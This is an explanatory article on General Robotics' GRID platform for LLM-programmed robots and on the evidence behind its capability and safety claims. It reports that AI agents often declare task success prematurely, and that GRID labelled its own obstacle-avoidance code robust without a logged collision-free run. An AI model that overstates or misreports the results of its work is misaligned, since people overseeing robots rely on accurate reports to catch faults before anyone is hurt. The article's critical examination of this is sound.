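# Ashish Kapoor, General Robotics and the GRID robot intelligence platform

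## Who is Ashish Kapoor, and how did General Robotics begin?

Ashish Kapoor is a roboticist and the chief executive of General Robotics, a software company in Redmond, Washington, that he and several colleagues started in 2023 as Scaled Foundations. Its product, GRID (General Robot Intelligence Development), is a platform for programming robots of many makes and shapes. A user describes a job in ordinary words, and a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, plans the job and writes the robot's program. The user can try the program in a simulator before running it on a real machine.

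Kapoor studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and earned his doctorate at the MIT Media Laboratory, according to the speaker's biography in *GRID*, Oregon State University's notice of a seminar he gave there. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in September 2026 that he worked at Microsoft for 17 years and rose to general manager of its autonomous systems and robotics research group. *One Brain, Infinite Robots. Ashish Kapoor Scales Up General Robotics*, the summary of a ScaleApp Podcasts interview, gives the figure as 18 years. As a boy in India he wanted to be an air force pilot, and he later flew his own kit airplane. Much of his robotics work has also been about aircraft.

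### AirSim

Every robot runs on a perception-action loop, in which sensors take a reading, software chooses an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors read again. A robot usually runs several loops at once, some nested inside others. In a drone, one loop makes corrections many times a second to keep it level, while a slower loop steers it towards a landing pad. Engineers can use trial and error to train a neural network to choose the actions, but this may take an enormous number of trials, and crashing a drone during training is expensive.

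A simulator lets developers test a drone without the cost of crashing a real one. *AirSim* (Shah, Dey and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source simulator that plugs into Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, and simulates everything outside the drone's own control software. GeekWire credits Kapoor with creating AirSim, but the Oregon State biography's term, "co-invented", is more accurate, since he was the last of the paper's four authors, all at Microsoft Research.

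In each cycle, AirSim sends simulated sensor readings to the flight controller, the low-level software that keeps the aircraft stable. The flight controller works out motor commands, just as it would in real flight. A model of the vehicle turns those commands into forces. Each propeller's thrust is proportional to the command, the density of the air, the square of the propeller's top speed and the fourth power of its diameter. A physics engine adds gravity and drag and computes how the aircraft will be moving a thousandth of a second later. AirSim then generates new sensor readings from that state, with deliberate imperfections such as a GPS lag of about 200 milliseconds and barometer drift on long flights. Meanwhile, Unreal Engine draws what the drone's cameras would see.

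AirSim uses the same commands as a real drone for steering and reading sensors, so a developer can in principle move a program from one to the other unchanged. Shah and colleagues warned, however, that simulated worlds are often too simple for learned behaviour to carry over easily, and they compared simulated and real flights for only one kind of vehicle, a four-propeller drone. Microsoft's *Rapidly enabling autonomy at scale with simulation* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained software in AirSim to choose camera shots as a film director would, with people judging the results.

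### ChatGPT for Robotics

The other work behind GRID is *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023). Normally a specialist writes and rewrites a robot's code. *ChatGPT for Robotics* explored having ChatGPT write it, supervised by a user who need not be an engineer. Kapoor was again the last of four authors. By June 2023, he and the lead author, Sai Vemprala, listed Scaled Foundations as their employer, and the other two were at Microsoft.

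An engineer first writes a library of high-level functions with descriptive names, each a wrapper around existing robot software. A command such as `move_to(x, y, z)` may run a route planner and an obstacle-avoidance system. The prompt to ChatGPT then contains the goal and a list of the functions it may use, and ChatGPT returns a program. The user reads it or runs it in a simulator, and tells ChatGPT what to fix until the program looks good enough to put on the robot.

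The paper's best-known examples are household tasks. In one, the researchers told ChatGPT about a robot, a fridge, a bowl, a pan, some oil and a stove, gave it four functions (locate an object, go to a place, pick something up, use it) and asked it to make an omelette. ChatGPT wrote about twenty lines of code to fetch eggs, crack them into the bowl, oil the pan, pour in the eggs and light the stove. The steps are mostly in a sensible order, but some lines send the robot to coordinates and others to an object's name, and the prompt didn't make clear which to use. The code also has the robot put the pan on the stove without first going there.

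A list of permitted functions limits what a program can make a robot do, but the program may still be wrong. The limit also depends on the quality of the list. ChatGPT made up parameters for functions that the researchers had described too loosely. When they prompted it to build larger behaviours, it combined the permitted functions into new ones, which the researchers counted as a strength.

Vemprala and colleagues wrote that using ChatGPT this way "is not a fully automated process". They wanted a human "on the loop", watching and ready to step in, and they recommended simulator checks before any real deployment. Alongside the paper, they released a version of AirSim connected to ChatGPT so that anyone could try the method on a simulated drone. GRID grew out of this combination of a simulator and an LLM that writes code.

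### Why robot training data are scarce

ChatGPT rests on a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and reused as the starting point for many tasks. By 2023 such models dominated work on text and images, but robotics lagged. In *GRID*, the company's first paper on its platform, Vemprala, Chen and colleagues (2023) attributed much of this lag to data. Text and images can be collected from the web, but there is no comparable store of robot experience. Recording it on real machines is slow and expensive, and the recordings are hard to combine because robots carry different sensors in different places and each sensor runs at its own rate. Companies that already operate robots seldom organise their records for sharing. Recordings also vary with the operator, since two pilots inspecting the same wind turbine will fly at different speeds and distances.

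Some developers have gathered the data themselves. Generalist, a robotics company, has people wear pincers that record their hand movements as they do manual work, and it claims to have more than half a million hours of recordings, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, an Ars Technica article of April 2026. The shortage is therefore less severe than it was in 2023, at least for companies that can pay for data collection on that scale.

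Scaled Foundations took a cheaper approach, reusing existing foundation models, many of them built for tasks outside robotics, and generating more data in simulation. Its simulator, AirGen, extends AirSim and can vary the lighting, time of day, altitude and terrain, so developers can record as many practice flights as they want. As with earlier simulators, the usefulness of the data depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real conditions.

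General Robotics hopes to reuse skills across form factors. A skill is a bounded robot capability, such as detecting an object or planning a grasp, that other software can call. A form factor is a type of robot body, and GRID works with five: arm, humanoid, quadruped (a four-legged robot), wheeled robot and drone. The company described both in its October 2025 paper, *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*. An object-detection skill can work on a drone as well as an arm, so a developer doesn't have to collect data and build it twice. The company leaves routines such as walking on the robot they belong to.

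### From Scaled Foundations to General Robotics

In 2023, Scaled Foundations had five employees, focused on drones, and was backed by Khosla Ventures and E14 Fund. It billed itself as "ChatGPT for robots", a phrase GeekWire used as the headline of its launch story on 27 September (Bek, 2023, *‘ChatGPT for robots’*).

Published accounts together name four founders of General Robotics: Kapoor, Vemprala, Dinesh Narayanan and Shuhang Chen. All four co-wrote the first GRID paper. The accounts' lists of founders are more incomplete than contradictory. GeekWire and SiliconANGLE's *General Robotics’ GRID platform engineers itself, cutting robot setup to hours* (2026) both name Kapoor, Vemprala and Chen, while *General Robotics*, by the venture firm Bee Partners, lists only Kapoor and Narayanan. A September 2026 press release from General Robotics (2026) calls Kapoor "founder and CEO" and names no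 other founder.

That paper came out in October 2023, when GRID was in its alpha version. All its experiments used a drone in the AirGen simulator. In one, the drone looked for survivors around a wildfire, and in another it landed on a mock oil rig in simulated snow and fog. Vemprala and his co-authors said they hoped to add other types of robot soon. An open beta followed in July 2024. By March 2025, GRID also included Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and anyone with a browser could sign up for a free version, Open GRID. The company had also expanded beyond drones by then, and a workbook from that month, hosted by NVIDIA, has users program a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

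Scaled Foundations became General Robotics between April and June 2025. NVIDIA (2025) still called the company Scaled Foundations in its posts for National Robotics Week, held in April. On 23 June, the hardware maker Trossen Robotics (2025) announced a partnership with General Robotics.

Sometime after the renaming, the company shut down Open GRID. The only reason given in an undated notice on its home page, General Robotics' *General Robot Intelligence Development Platform*, is that the service had reached the end of its planned development. GRID continues as a product for large organisations. The closure makes the company's claims harder to check, because Open GRID was the version outsiders could use without becoming customers.

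General Robotics raised most of its money in April 2026. Construct Capital led the round, and Khosla Ventures, Accenture Ventures, NVIDIA and Valo Ventures also invested. The data firm PitchBook put the round at $25 million, and GeekWire reported that the company had raised nearly $34 million in total by September. For comparison, Physical Intelligence, which trains foundation models for robots, has raised more than $2 billion.

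Accenture (2026), the consulting group, published its own announcement on 15 April. It did not disclose the terms, but said the two companies would work together to bring GRID to manufacturers, logistics firms and similar clients. In the same announcement, Kapoor argued that robot hardware and AI models were improving fast while "real-world impact is constrained by the lack of a unified intelligence infrastructure", which is what his company sells. Praise from Accenture or NVIDIA is not an outside opinion, because both have invested in General Robotics. Accenture will also be recommending the firm to clients, and NVIDIA supplies the simulator inside GRID while developing robot models and deployment tools of its own.

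The headcount has grown quickly, though the published figures come from different dates. ScaleApp Podcasts puts the team at 25. Consulting.us' *Accenture invests in General Robotics to advance physical AI in manufacturing* (2026) counted 36 employees on LinkedIn in April, and GeekWire reported about 50 in September 2026, most of them engineers. The number of customers has grown more slowly. The podcast summary lists about ten, with a target of 100 within 12 to 18 months. Kapoor told GeekWire in September that the company had roughly a dozen, all large enterprises, in manufacturing, logistics, energy and defence, and that revenue was in the millions of dollars. He named one of them, HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which he said had been working with the company for about a year and a half.

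### Where Kapoor makes his case

Kapoor has put the argument for GRID to researchers, developers, business owners and the press, and it changes somewhat with the audience.

On 7 February 2025 he gave a research talk in Oregon State University's robotics seminar. The flyer, Oregon State University's *GRID* (2025), advertised free entry, but the core audience was the university's own roboticists. In the invitation, Oregon State University's *Robotics Seminar 2/7*, the organiser reminded them that they were all expected to attend. The talk's abstract follows that of the 2023 GRID paper nearly word for word, but changes the description of the demonstration scenarios from "aerial" to "heterogeneous".

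A month later Kapoor and Vemprala ran a hands-on lab at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference. The session page, NVIDIA's *Introduction to Robot Simulation* (2025), listed experience with Python and a basic knowledge of how robots are put together as prerequisites. Participants began with a working simulation, wrote a program for a task, combined it with several AI models and then saw how to move the result to a real robot. The simulation ran on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, so the lab taught people to use NVIDIA's software as well as GRID. NVIDIA has since turned the lab into an online course, *Develop, Simulate, and Deploy Robot Intelligence With General Robotics*, with an introduction by Kapoor and a link to the unedited recording. The course is the fullest public record of how he and Vemprala present the platform.

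Kapoor also spoke on the ScaleApp podcast, which Dan Isenberg hosts for owners of growing businesses. They discussed hiring, choosing investors and the state of the market, and Kapoor claimed that 150 large enterprises had robots that were not in productive use. "Access to capital is easy," he said, but finding investors who can really help is hard.

Kapoor also posts on X and gives press interviews, usually when the company has something to announce. He spoke to GeekWire in September 2026 about Auto-Engineering, the company's name for AI agents that do much of the work of connecting new robots and building skills for them. He said a customer's project had previously needed a team of experts, which he called "clearly non-scalable, clearly very expensive".

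## How does GRID turn an instruction into robot action?

GRID uses an LLM to split a job into small steps and choose their order, then uses different software for each step. The main alternative is a monolithic model, one neural network trained to map sensor input and instructions directly to robot actions. General Robotics decided against that approach, mostly because robot data are scarce.

### Separate modules or one large model

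The 2023 GRID paper, which Kapoor wrote with Vemprala and other colleagues, made an early version of the argument, saying that a single network running from sensors to motors "is not scalable". Besides the shortage of data, it pointed out that arms, drones and rovers have different motors and controllers, which makes it harder for one network to cover them all. Engineers also have reliable methods for tasks such as keeping a vehicle on a planned path, and a single network may not use them.

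The company made a fuller case for using separate components in *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*, which names no individual authors. Developers can train an object detector on ordinary photographs, which are far more plentiful than recordings of robot arms. When a better detector comes out, they can swap it in without retraining everything else. If the robot grabs the wrong thing, they can check what the detector found, then the planned grasp, to see which step failed. This is harder with a monolithic model, which has few readable intermediate steps. The company also warned that a network trained on demonstrations may copy the movements without learning the task.

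The best evidence on the other side comes from Generalist, the company that records people's hand movements. Generalist trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, on these recordings and no robot data at all. It then needed about one hour of robot data for each new task. GEN-1's reported 99% reliability is an average over three tasks:

| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
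| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist also showed long runs without human intervention, such as folding 86 T-shirts and packing more than 1,800 blocks. Such runs can include fumbles that the robot recovered from. Some other tasks Generalist tried didn't reach 99%, and it said some jobs would need even higher rates or speeds.

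By August, a successor model could attempt a short task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that the average success rate over ten tasks was 59%, and that it rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task.

These results weaken the argument from scarce data, since recordings of people can replace most of the robot data. They also weaken the argument that modules are easier to extend, because five minutes of data is a small requirement for a new skill. The argument about inspection is less affected. Generalist noted that GEN-1 sometimes improvises, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside, and called such behaviour "at times a liability".

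A developer could also use both approaches. In principle, a model like GEN-1 could be one of the skills that GRID's LLM calls.

### The 2023 design

The first version of GRID used what the company called a Foundation Mosaic, a set of existing foundation models coordinated by an LLM, GPT-4. GPT-4 read descriptions of the models, picked the ones it needed and wrote code to connect them. In one test, a user asked for a safe place to land a drone. GPT-4 first called a model that answers questions about images, and that model reported grassy areas. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to an object or surface, then outlined the grass. A third model estimated depth across the image, and GPT-4's code picked a patch that was grassy and flat.

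One LLM, the "actor", proposed a plan, and another, the "critic", suggested changes. They repeated this until the plan was settled. The actor then wrote the code and corrected it using error messages and results from simulated runs in AirGen. Vemprala and colleagues said this arrangement reduced errors, but didn't say by how much.

They also stressed the need for models small enough to run on the robot's own computer, supplemented by larger cloud models when the robot had a connection. Two years later, the company preferred to run most skills in the cloud.

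### The 2025 design

*Agentic Architectures for Robotics* describes a system with three main parts: a library of skills, a common set of robot commands, and an orchestrator. The orchestrator is an LLM agent that chooses skills, orders them and reacts to their results. In most of the paper's experiments, the LLM was GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.

**Skills.** A robot's onboard computer can usually run only a few models, and engineers often have to compress each one to fit its chip. GRID instead runs skills on cloud servers, where each can have its own processor. In one test, a depth model handled about five images a second, and running a segmentation model alongside it didn't slow it down. Adding an object detector cut the rate to three, and adding a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, cut it to one. The rate fell because the program waited for the slowest model before moving on.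 When the company ran each model in its own thread, the fast ones returned to full speed.

In the paper's chess demonstration, GPT-5 at first chose the moves for a robot arm to play. The company then added a module, the chess engine Stockfish, as a skill, and the play improved markedly. The LLM still kept track of the game, directed the arm and answered questions about the opening.

**Robot commands.** GRID's unified robot API is a common set of commands for all robots of the same form factor, whoever made them. A program can send `move_to(pose)`, where a pose is a position and an orientation, to a UR5 or a Franka arm, and underlying software translates the command for that machine. Simulated robots take the same commands. A program written for an arm won't run on a drone without changes, because the API can't make up for missing hardware such as a gripper.

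The orchestrator calls both skills and robot commands as tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting LLMs to outside software. Each tool comes with a description, examples, and a list of its inputs and outputs, so an LLM can use a new detector even if it was not in its training data.

The orchestrator can use these tools in two ways. In tool invocation mode, it calls one or more tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. In code generation mode, it writes a Python program that calls the tools and adds any calculations or loops the job requires. This lets it handle jobs that a simple chain of tools can't.

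*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of robots led by general-purpose AI models, reports a test outside GRID in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 71.7% of trials when it wrote blocks of Python and 63.1% when it called tools. Both methods used the same planner, available movements and limit on calls.

For harder jobs, the orchestrator can hand work to other LLM agents. A planner breaks the job into steps and must cite the documentation or example behind each one. A coder turns the plan into a program, and a critic checks the output and proposes retries. The citations let a developer trace a robot's movement back to the line of code, the planned step and the document behind it, but they don't guarantee that the LLM understood the document. Agents can also start a simulation, run their code in it and revise the code. The company presents this as a safety measure as well.

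GRID has two kinds of memory. Observational memory holds what the robot has seen. For each image, it stores a caption and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. After a robot had toured an office, a user asked where a box labelled "OXG" was, and GRID answered that it was on a black shelf unit. Given a stock photograph of a UR5 arm, GRID also found the arm in the distance in the robot's images, a detail that a caption would probably have left out. Operational memory holds what the robot has done, including tool calls, code and logs, and can also hold manuals and site rules.

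### Picking up an apple and clearing a table

The paper's clearest example is a request to a UR5e arm to pick up a red apple and place it in a silver cup. Working in code generation mode, GRID wrote a program with these steps:

1. Take a colour image and a depth image from a ZED stereo camera. The camera has two lenses and works out distance from the difference between their views, so the program doesn't need a separate depth model.
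2. Send the colour image and the words "red apple" to a segmentation model, which marks the apple's pixels.
3. Send both images, the marked pixels and the camera's calibration to a grasp-prediction skill, which returns poses for the gripper.
4. Move the gripper close to the apple, then in to grasp it, and lift.
5. Use a vision-language model to locate the cup, and place the apple there.

The calibration converts a point in an image into a position in the room. If a point is *u* pixels to the right of the image centre and *Z* metres away, and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, the point lies *uZ/f* metres to the right. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre and 0.6 metres away is 0.1 metres to the right. An error in the depth reading therefore shifts the planned grasp sideways as well as forwards or back.

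The program ran open-loop, meaning the LLM took no part after writing it. If someone had moved the apple after the camera took its picture, the arm would have reached for the old spot. Errors also build up along a chain of modules. For illustration, if each of the five steps worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the whole program would succeed only about 77% of the time. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* lists errors passed up from individual skills among GRID's limitations.

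The company then saved the pick-and-place program as a tool and gave GRID a broader request, to clean up the table and put everything in the bin on the left. A vision-language model described the scene as a table with objects including a plastic bag, a can and a bottle. The orchestrator called the tool for one object at a time and tried again when a detection or grasp failed. It could react only between calls, because each pick was still a fixed program.

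Retrying works only if the system notices the failure. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, AI agents often declare success too early. In one simulated benchmark, researchers stopped the tools from reporting whether a task had succeeded, so the agents had to judge for themselves. One system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5, and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1.

General Robotics says the pick-and-place program also handled cans, fruit and computer hard drives without further training. The company gives no success rates for the apple, the table or these other objects, so these single demonstrations show that GRID can do such jobs but not how often it would fail.

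### Do stronger language models still need skills?

GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, can control a robot directly by giving target positions as numbers. On the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, it succeeded in 22.48% of trials this way, more than any of the 40 public robot models listed at the time. An earlier model using the same controls succeeded in 0.88%.

Another benchmark covered in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* tested skill libraries directly. Restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to skills chosen from a library raised its success rate from 11% to 63%, but the same restriction lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%. When Astra could use, change or ignore each skill, it scored 85%, still below the 92% it reached without skills, although it used 14.1% fewer tokens (the units of text that an LLM processes). A fixed library can therefore limit a strong model. GRID's code generation mode gives the LLM some of the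 freedom Astra had, by letting it write its own routines around the skills.

Astra is weaker at physical control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot tested it on arms, hands, mobile robots and humanoids. Astra made useful decisions about tasks but struggled to coordinate finger contacts when turning objects in a robot hand. *VICTR* (2026) similarly found, in a small pilot with five attempts per task and condition, that Astra planned well but models trained for a particular robot carried out the movements better. In a third set of tests, Astra solved none of 11 walking and other locomotion tasks.

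This supports GRID's division of labour, though for a different reason from the one the company gave in 2023. A strong LLM may need less help with planning, but it still benefits from specialised software for moving the robot.

### Where the humanoid skills come from

Humanoids are hard to control because they must balance while using their hands. GRID's humanoid skills come from DreamControl, a training method that Kapoor developed with colleagues at General Robotics and two universities. In *DreamControl*, Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to open drawers, press lift buttons and pick up boxes, among other tasks.

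DreamControl starts with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic human movement. A developer gives the model a phrase such as "open the drawer" and specifies where the wrist should be at a certain moment. Software then fits the resulting movement to the robot's joints and discards unsuitable versions.

A simulated robot then learns the skill through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. It earns reward for staying close to the generated movement and for completing the task, and loses reward for jerky actions and sliding feet. Because it has the generated movement as an example, it does not have to discover by chance how to bend, reach and stay upright all at once. After training, the robot can perform the skill without the example.

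The first version needed a lot of manual adjustment, because a movement that put a human hand on a drawer handle could miss the handle once fitted to the robot. *DreamControl-v2* (Harithas, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) converts the human recordings to the robot's body before training the diffusion model. A fully automated form of the first method succeeded in only 4% of simulated trials on two harder tasks, opening a drawer and squatting to pick something up. The new version succeeded in 96% and 94%, respectively. Across its eight skills, its success rate in simulation ranged from 91% to 100%, with 100 randomised trials per skill. The evidence from the real robot is video, without success rates.

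In the 2025 GRID paper, a G1 robot brought a bag of crisps to the nearest person. A vision-language model located the bag, and a DreamControl skill picked it up. Other skills then found the person, walked the robot over and handed them the bag. A human approved each step.

### Delay and onboard control

Running skills in the cloud adds delay. General Robotics measured this delay by sending 640×480-pixel images from a computer in Seattle to a cloud region in the western United States. The figures below are averages for an H100, a powerful NVIDIA processor. The images were sent over WebSocket, which keeps a connection open between requests. The last column shows how far a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel before the answer came back.

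| Skill | Average delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 100 ms | 0.10 m |
| Depth estimate | 136 ms | 0.14 m |
| Object detection | 216 ms | 0.22 m |
| Vision-language answer | 1,380 ms | 1.4 m |

The network caused more than half of the delay for the depth estimate. For the vision-language answer, the model took 1,337 of the 1,380 milliseconds, so a better connection would hardly help. On an older T4 processor, the same answer took 3.3 seconds.

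The full delay on a working robot is longer. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends measuring the age of an observation, the time between a camera capturing an image and the resulting action taking effect. That also includes reading the camera, deciding what to do and moving the motors. Simulations often hide the delay by pausing while the model runs. In one test of eight vision-language models, letting the simulated world keep moving raised collisions by a factor of 12.3 and cut the rate of safe success from 19.8% to 0.7%.

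A delay of 0.14 seconds may be acceptable for choosing a direction at walking pace, as GRID did when a Unitree Go2 robot dog was searching for a yellow warning sign. A depth model in the cloud helped choose the safest direction, and the program sent the robot a velocity.

A legged robot has to correct its balance much faster than it has to recognise objects or plan. If it relied on a cloud model for balance, it would fall if it had to wait for a response or lost its connection. General Robotics therefore keeps walking controllers and safety fallbacks on the robot, and runs slower work such as object recognition and planning in the cloud.

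## What does the company mean by safe robot AI, and what has it shown?

General Robotics wrote on its home page that "safety is not a layer to add later; it's a foundation". The company said it builds "mechanisms for blame assignment and interpretability" into GRID's architecture. Blame assignment means finding out which part of the software caused a failure. The company also said its approach was built for safety-critical use and argued that robots must meet "rigorous safety standards", but it didn't name a specific standard, such as ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots.

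The company doesn't always give safety the same prominence. An April job advertisement, *Robotics Engineer* (General Robotics, 2026), describes the company's mission as "rapid, robust, and safe deployment". Five months later, General Robotics (2026) announced Auto-Engineering in a press release that doesn't mention safety. Its closest claim is that GRID monitors failures and identifies what to change next.

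The 2023 GRID paper is still the best source for a definition. Vemprala and colleagues, including Kapoor, wrote that they were mainly discussing "safety issues due to bugs or incompleteness in AI engineering". Examples would include a detector that misses a person or a program that ignores an obstacle. Deliberate misuse mostly falls outside this definition. They thought AI made robot safety harder because a robot's sensors show only part of its surroundings and because nobody can fully describe how a neural network will behave. A network may give a wrong answer with high confidence when a scene is unlike its training data. They wrote that foundation models trained on far more data might avoid this, but called it "an important open problem".

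### Testing in simulation

Simulation feedback means using results from simulated runs to correct generated code or train models. Vemprala and colleagues proposed three forms. In the simplest, the LLM revises its code after simulated runs, as the actor did in GRID's first version. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can often show which step went wrong. In the second, developers use the simulator's automatic labels to retrain a single model, for example to help a detector recognise distant objects from a drone.

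The third form, reinforcement learning from simulation feedback, would retrain the LLM itself by rewarding it for programs that did well in simulation, much as OpenAI used people's ratings to train ChatGPT. Vemprala and colleagues argued that an LLM trained this way would behave predictably and follow safety protocols on real robots, but they reported no experiment. The company's 2025 paper doesn't describe retraining the LLM either. The idea also shares a weakness with all reinforcement learning. The model learns whatever earns the reward, and if the simulator contains no people, the LLM gets no practice at avoiding them.

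*Agentic Architectures for Robotics* gives the most detailed example of the simplest form of safety. The company asked GRID to write a "safe navigation" program for a simulated wheeled robot with one ordinary camera. The robot had to go 60 seconds without a collision. GRID started the simulator, used a depth model to estimate what was close, and wrote a rule for avoiding obstacles. It then ran the program, read the logs and revised the code until, according to the company, the robot met the requirement.

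The published log excerpts don't include that minute without a collision. In the first run, the program checked only the highest value in the centre of the depth image, and the robot hit something. GRID widened the area being checked, switched to the 90th percentile of the values and lowered the threshold for stopping from 200 to 100. The robot collided again because the readings never reached the lower threshold. GRID then moved the check to the upper part of the image and made the robot stop, turn right for a second and check again. After the next run, GRID labelled the program "robust for obstacle avoidance" because the robot was braking, turning and driving on as intended. The excerpt from that run contains no collision reading or running time. The company shortened the logs, so the collision-free run may be in a part it left out.

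Even a confirmed minute without a collision would be weak evidence. If collisions happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ per minute, the chance of seeing none in *T* minutes is e^(−λT). A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The cutoff is λ = ln 20/*T*, or about 3/*T*, so one minute without a collision can't rule out rates below about 3 collisions a minute. To show that a robot collides less than once in 1,000 hours, the tester would need about 3,000 hours without a collision, or four months of continuous running.

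Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A program that averages one collision a minute still has a 37% chance of getting through a given minute without a collision. If GRID wrote three programs with that same collision rate, the chance that at least one would pass is 75%. Running a fresh test after GRID has stopped editing would fix this.

Simulation can make long tests practical. The company points out that agents could run many simulations in parallel under different conditions, and a thousand copies would complete 3,000 hours of testing in three hours. The result would still apply only to the simulated world. Simulation is more convincing as a way to find faults, because one crash can expose a bug that thousands of hours without a crash might not reveal. In a 2018 paper that Vemprala and colleagues cite, Kapoor, Shromona Ghosh and others used a directed search for conditions that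 make a robot's controller fail.

### Tracing faults and reading plans

GRID's separate skills and logged steps help a developer find the cause of a failure after it happens, but preventing an accident requires a check that runs before the motors move. The company acknowledges in the 2025 paper that vision models can report things that aren't there, depth models can misjudge distances, and planners can fail in unfamiliar arrangements. The LLM's performance also depends on the wording of the prompt and the examples it receives, and too much code or history can degrade its reasoning.

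The company says developers can inspect each skill's output and so add checks between skills. For example, a program could compare two depth estimates and stop the robot if they disagreed. This is an advantage over a monolithic model. But the company reports no test in which an added check caught a fault, and it describes GRID as a universal framework "rather than a universal solution".

One demonstration shows the value of a readable plan. The company asked GRID to have a UR5 arm pick up a silver cup with a soda can on top. A vision-language model detected the can, and GRID planned to put it on the table before lifting the cup. The company argues that a robot without this explicit reasoning might have grabbed the cup directly. But if the model had missed the can, GRID could have produced an equally readable plan to lift the cup, with nothing in it to alert the reader to the mistake.

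The 2023 landing demonstration has a similar gap. GPT-4 looked for flat grass, but none of its steps checked for people on it.

In another 2023 experiment, a simulated drone had to avoid obstacles with a single colour camera. One of its models estimated time to collision from how quickly objects grew in the image. If an object is *s* pixels wide and its width is growing by *r* pixels a second, a drone approaching at constant speed will reach it in about *s/r* seconds. A mast that is 50 pixels wide and growing by 10 pixels a second is therefore about 5 seconds away. The method doesn't require the mast's real size or distance, but it requires enough visible detail to measure the growth, which a blank wall may not provide.

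GPT-4 used these estimates to write an obstacle-avoidance program. Vemprala and colleagues presented the result as evidence that combining models can "enable safety even with limited sensing". They showed images with arrows marking the directions the program classified as safe, and maps in which another model had detected thin wires. They didn't report how often the drone crashed.

### Restricted commands and human approval

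GRID's unified robot API also limits the commands an LLM can send to a robot. The company argues that LLMs without such an interface tend to issue unsafe low-level commands, and that GRID "enforces safer abstractions". In its own comparison of coding agents, one agent without GRID wrote joint commands that lacked safety limits.

A permitted command can still be dangerous. For example, `move_to(pose)` may drive an arm into someone standing in its path. The 2025 paper doesn't describe limits on speed or force, or a check for people nearby. The company also doesn't explain what would stop a program written in code generation mode from bypassing the API and communicating with the robot directly.

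When the company had a Unitree G1 humanoid fetch a bag of crisps, a person approved each step by hand because, as the company openly acknowledged, the robot had no effective emergency stop. Approval was a sensible precaution but a poor substitute for a stop button, because the person approves a movement before it starts and may need to interrupt it halfway through. Stopping a humanoid is also harder than stopping an arm fixed to a table, since cutting the power can make the humanoid fall.

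### Checking drone flights against the rules

To test GRID's operational memory as a store of safety rules, the company loaded a manual on Part 107, the US regulations for small drones, and asked GRID to assess proposed flights. GRID looked up the relevant passages and used a mapping service to check locations. The paper prints three of its answers:

| Proposed flight | GRID's verdict | Main reasons |
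|---|---|---|
| Roof scan at 420 feet, at twilight | No | Over the 400-foot limit unless the roof is at least 20 feet high; no mention of anti-collision lights |
| Roof scan at 380 feet, at twilight, crossing a public plaza | No | Possible flight over people; no mention of lights |
| Route with seven waypoints | Needs authorisation; medium risk | Within 5 miles of several airports |

The first two answers are reasonable and include what the pilot would have to change. The third cites "14 CFR 107.41: Operation in the vicinity of airports", but that title belongs to section 107.43, which forbids interfering with airport traffic. Section 107.41 is called "Operation in certain airspace" and requires permission from air traffic control to fly in controlled airspace around airports. GRID's explanation matches 107.41, so the mistake is in the title. The 5-mile distance isn't in either section. Whether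 a pilot needs permission depends on the boundaries of the airspace, which pilots look up on charts.

A more serious problem is that the straight line between the fifth and sixth waypoints crosses the runways of Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. The route starts in Renton, south of Seattle, and ends on the far side of the airport. GRID's answer correctly included the need for permission, but its "medium" risk rating is strange for this flight, and it doesn't name the airport. It also doesn't mention that Part 107 normally requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, although the route is about 13 kilometres long.

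A citation helps a reader check an answer like this one, but the reader still has to know what the answer leaves out. The company also doesn't describe anything that would keep the drone on the ground after GRID advised against the flight. In the printed examples, GRID gives advice before a flight, and a person or another program would have to enforce it.

### Control barrier functions

Kapoor has also studied control barrier functions, a stricter kind of safeguard that can mathematically guarantee a robot will stay within safe limits. He co-wrote a paper on them with Wenhao Luo and Wen Sun in 2022.

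A control barrier function *h* assigns a number to each state *x* of the robot, where the state might include its position and speed. The robot is safe when *h(x)* is zero or more. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x),

where *a* is a positive constant. Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall. Its designer can set *h* to the distance from the wall minus 0.5 metres. If *a* is 1 per second, a robot 2.5 metres from the wall has an *h* of 2 and may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At 1 metre from the wall, its limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre it may not move any closer. If the robot starts in a safe state and the controller always obeys the inequality, *h* can approach zero but never fall below it.

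A developer can apply this rule as a filter between the planner and the motors. The filter changes a command only if that command would break the inequality. It would work the same way whether a person or an LLM had written the program, so it would suit GRID, where an LLM writes the programs and nobody can fully predict its output.

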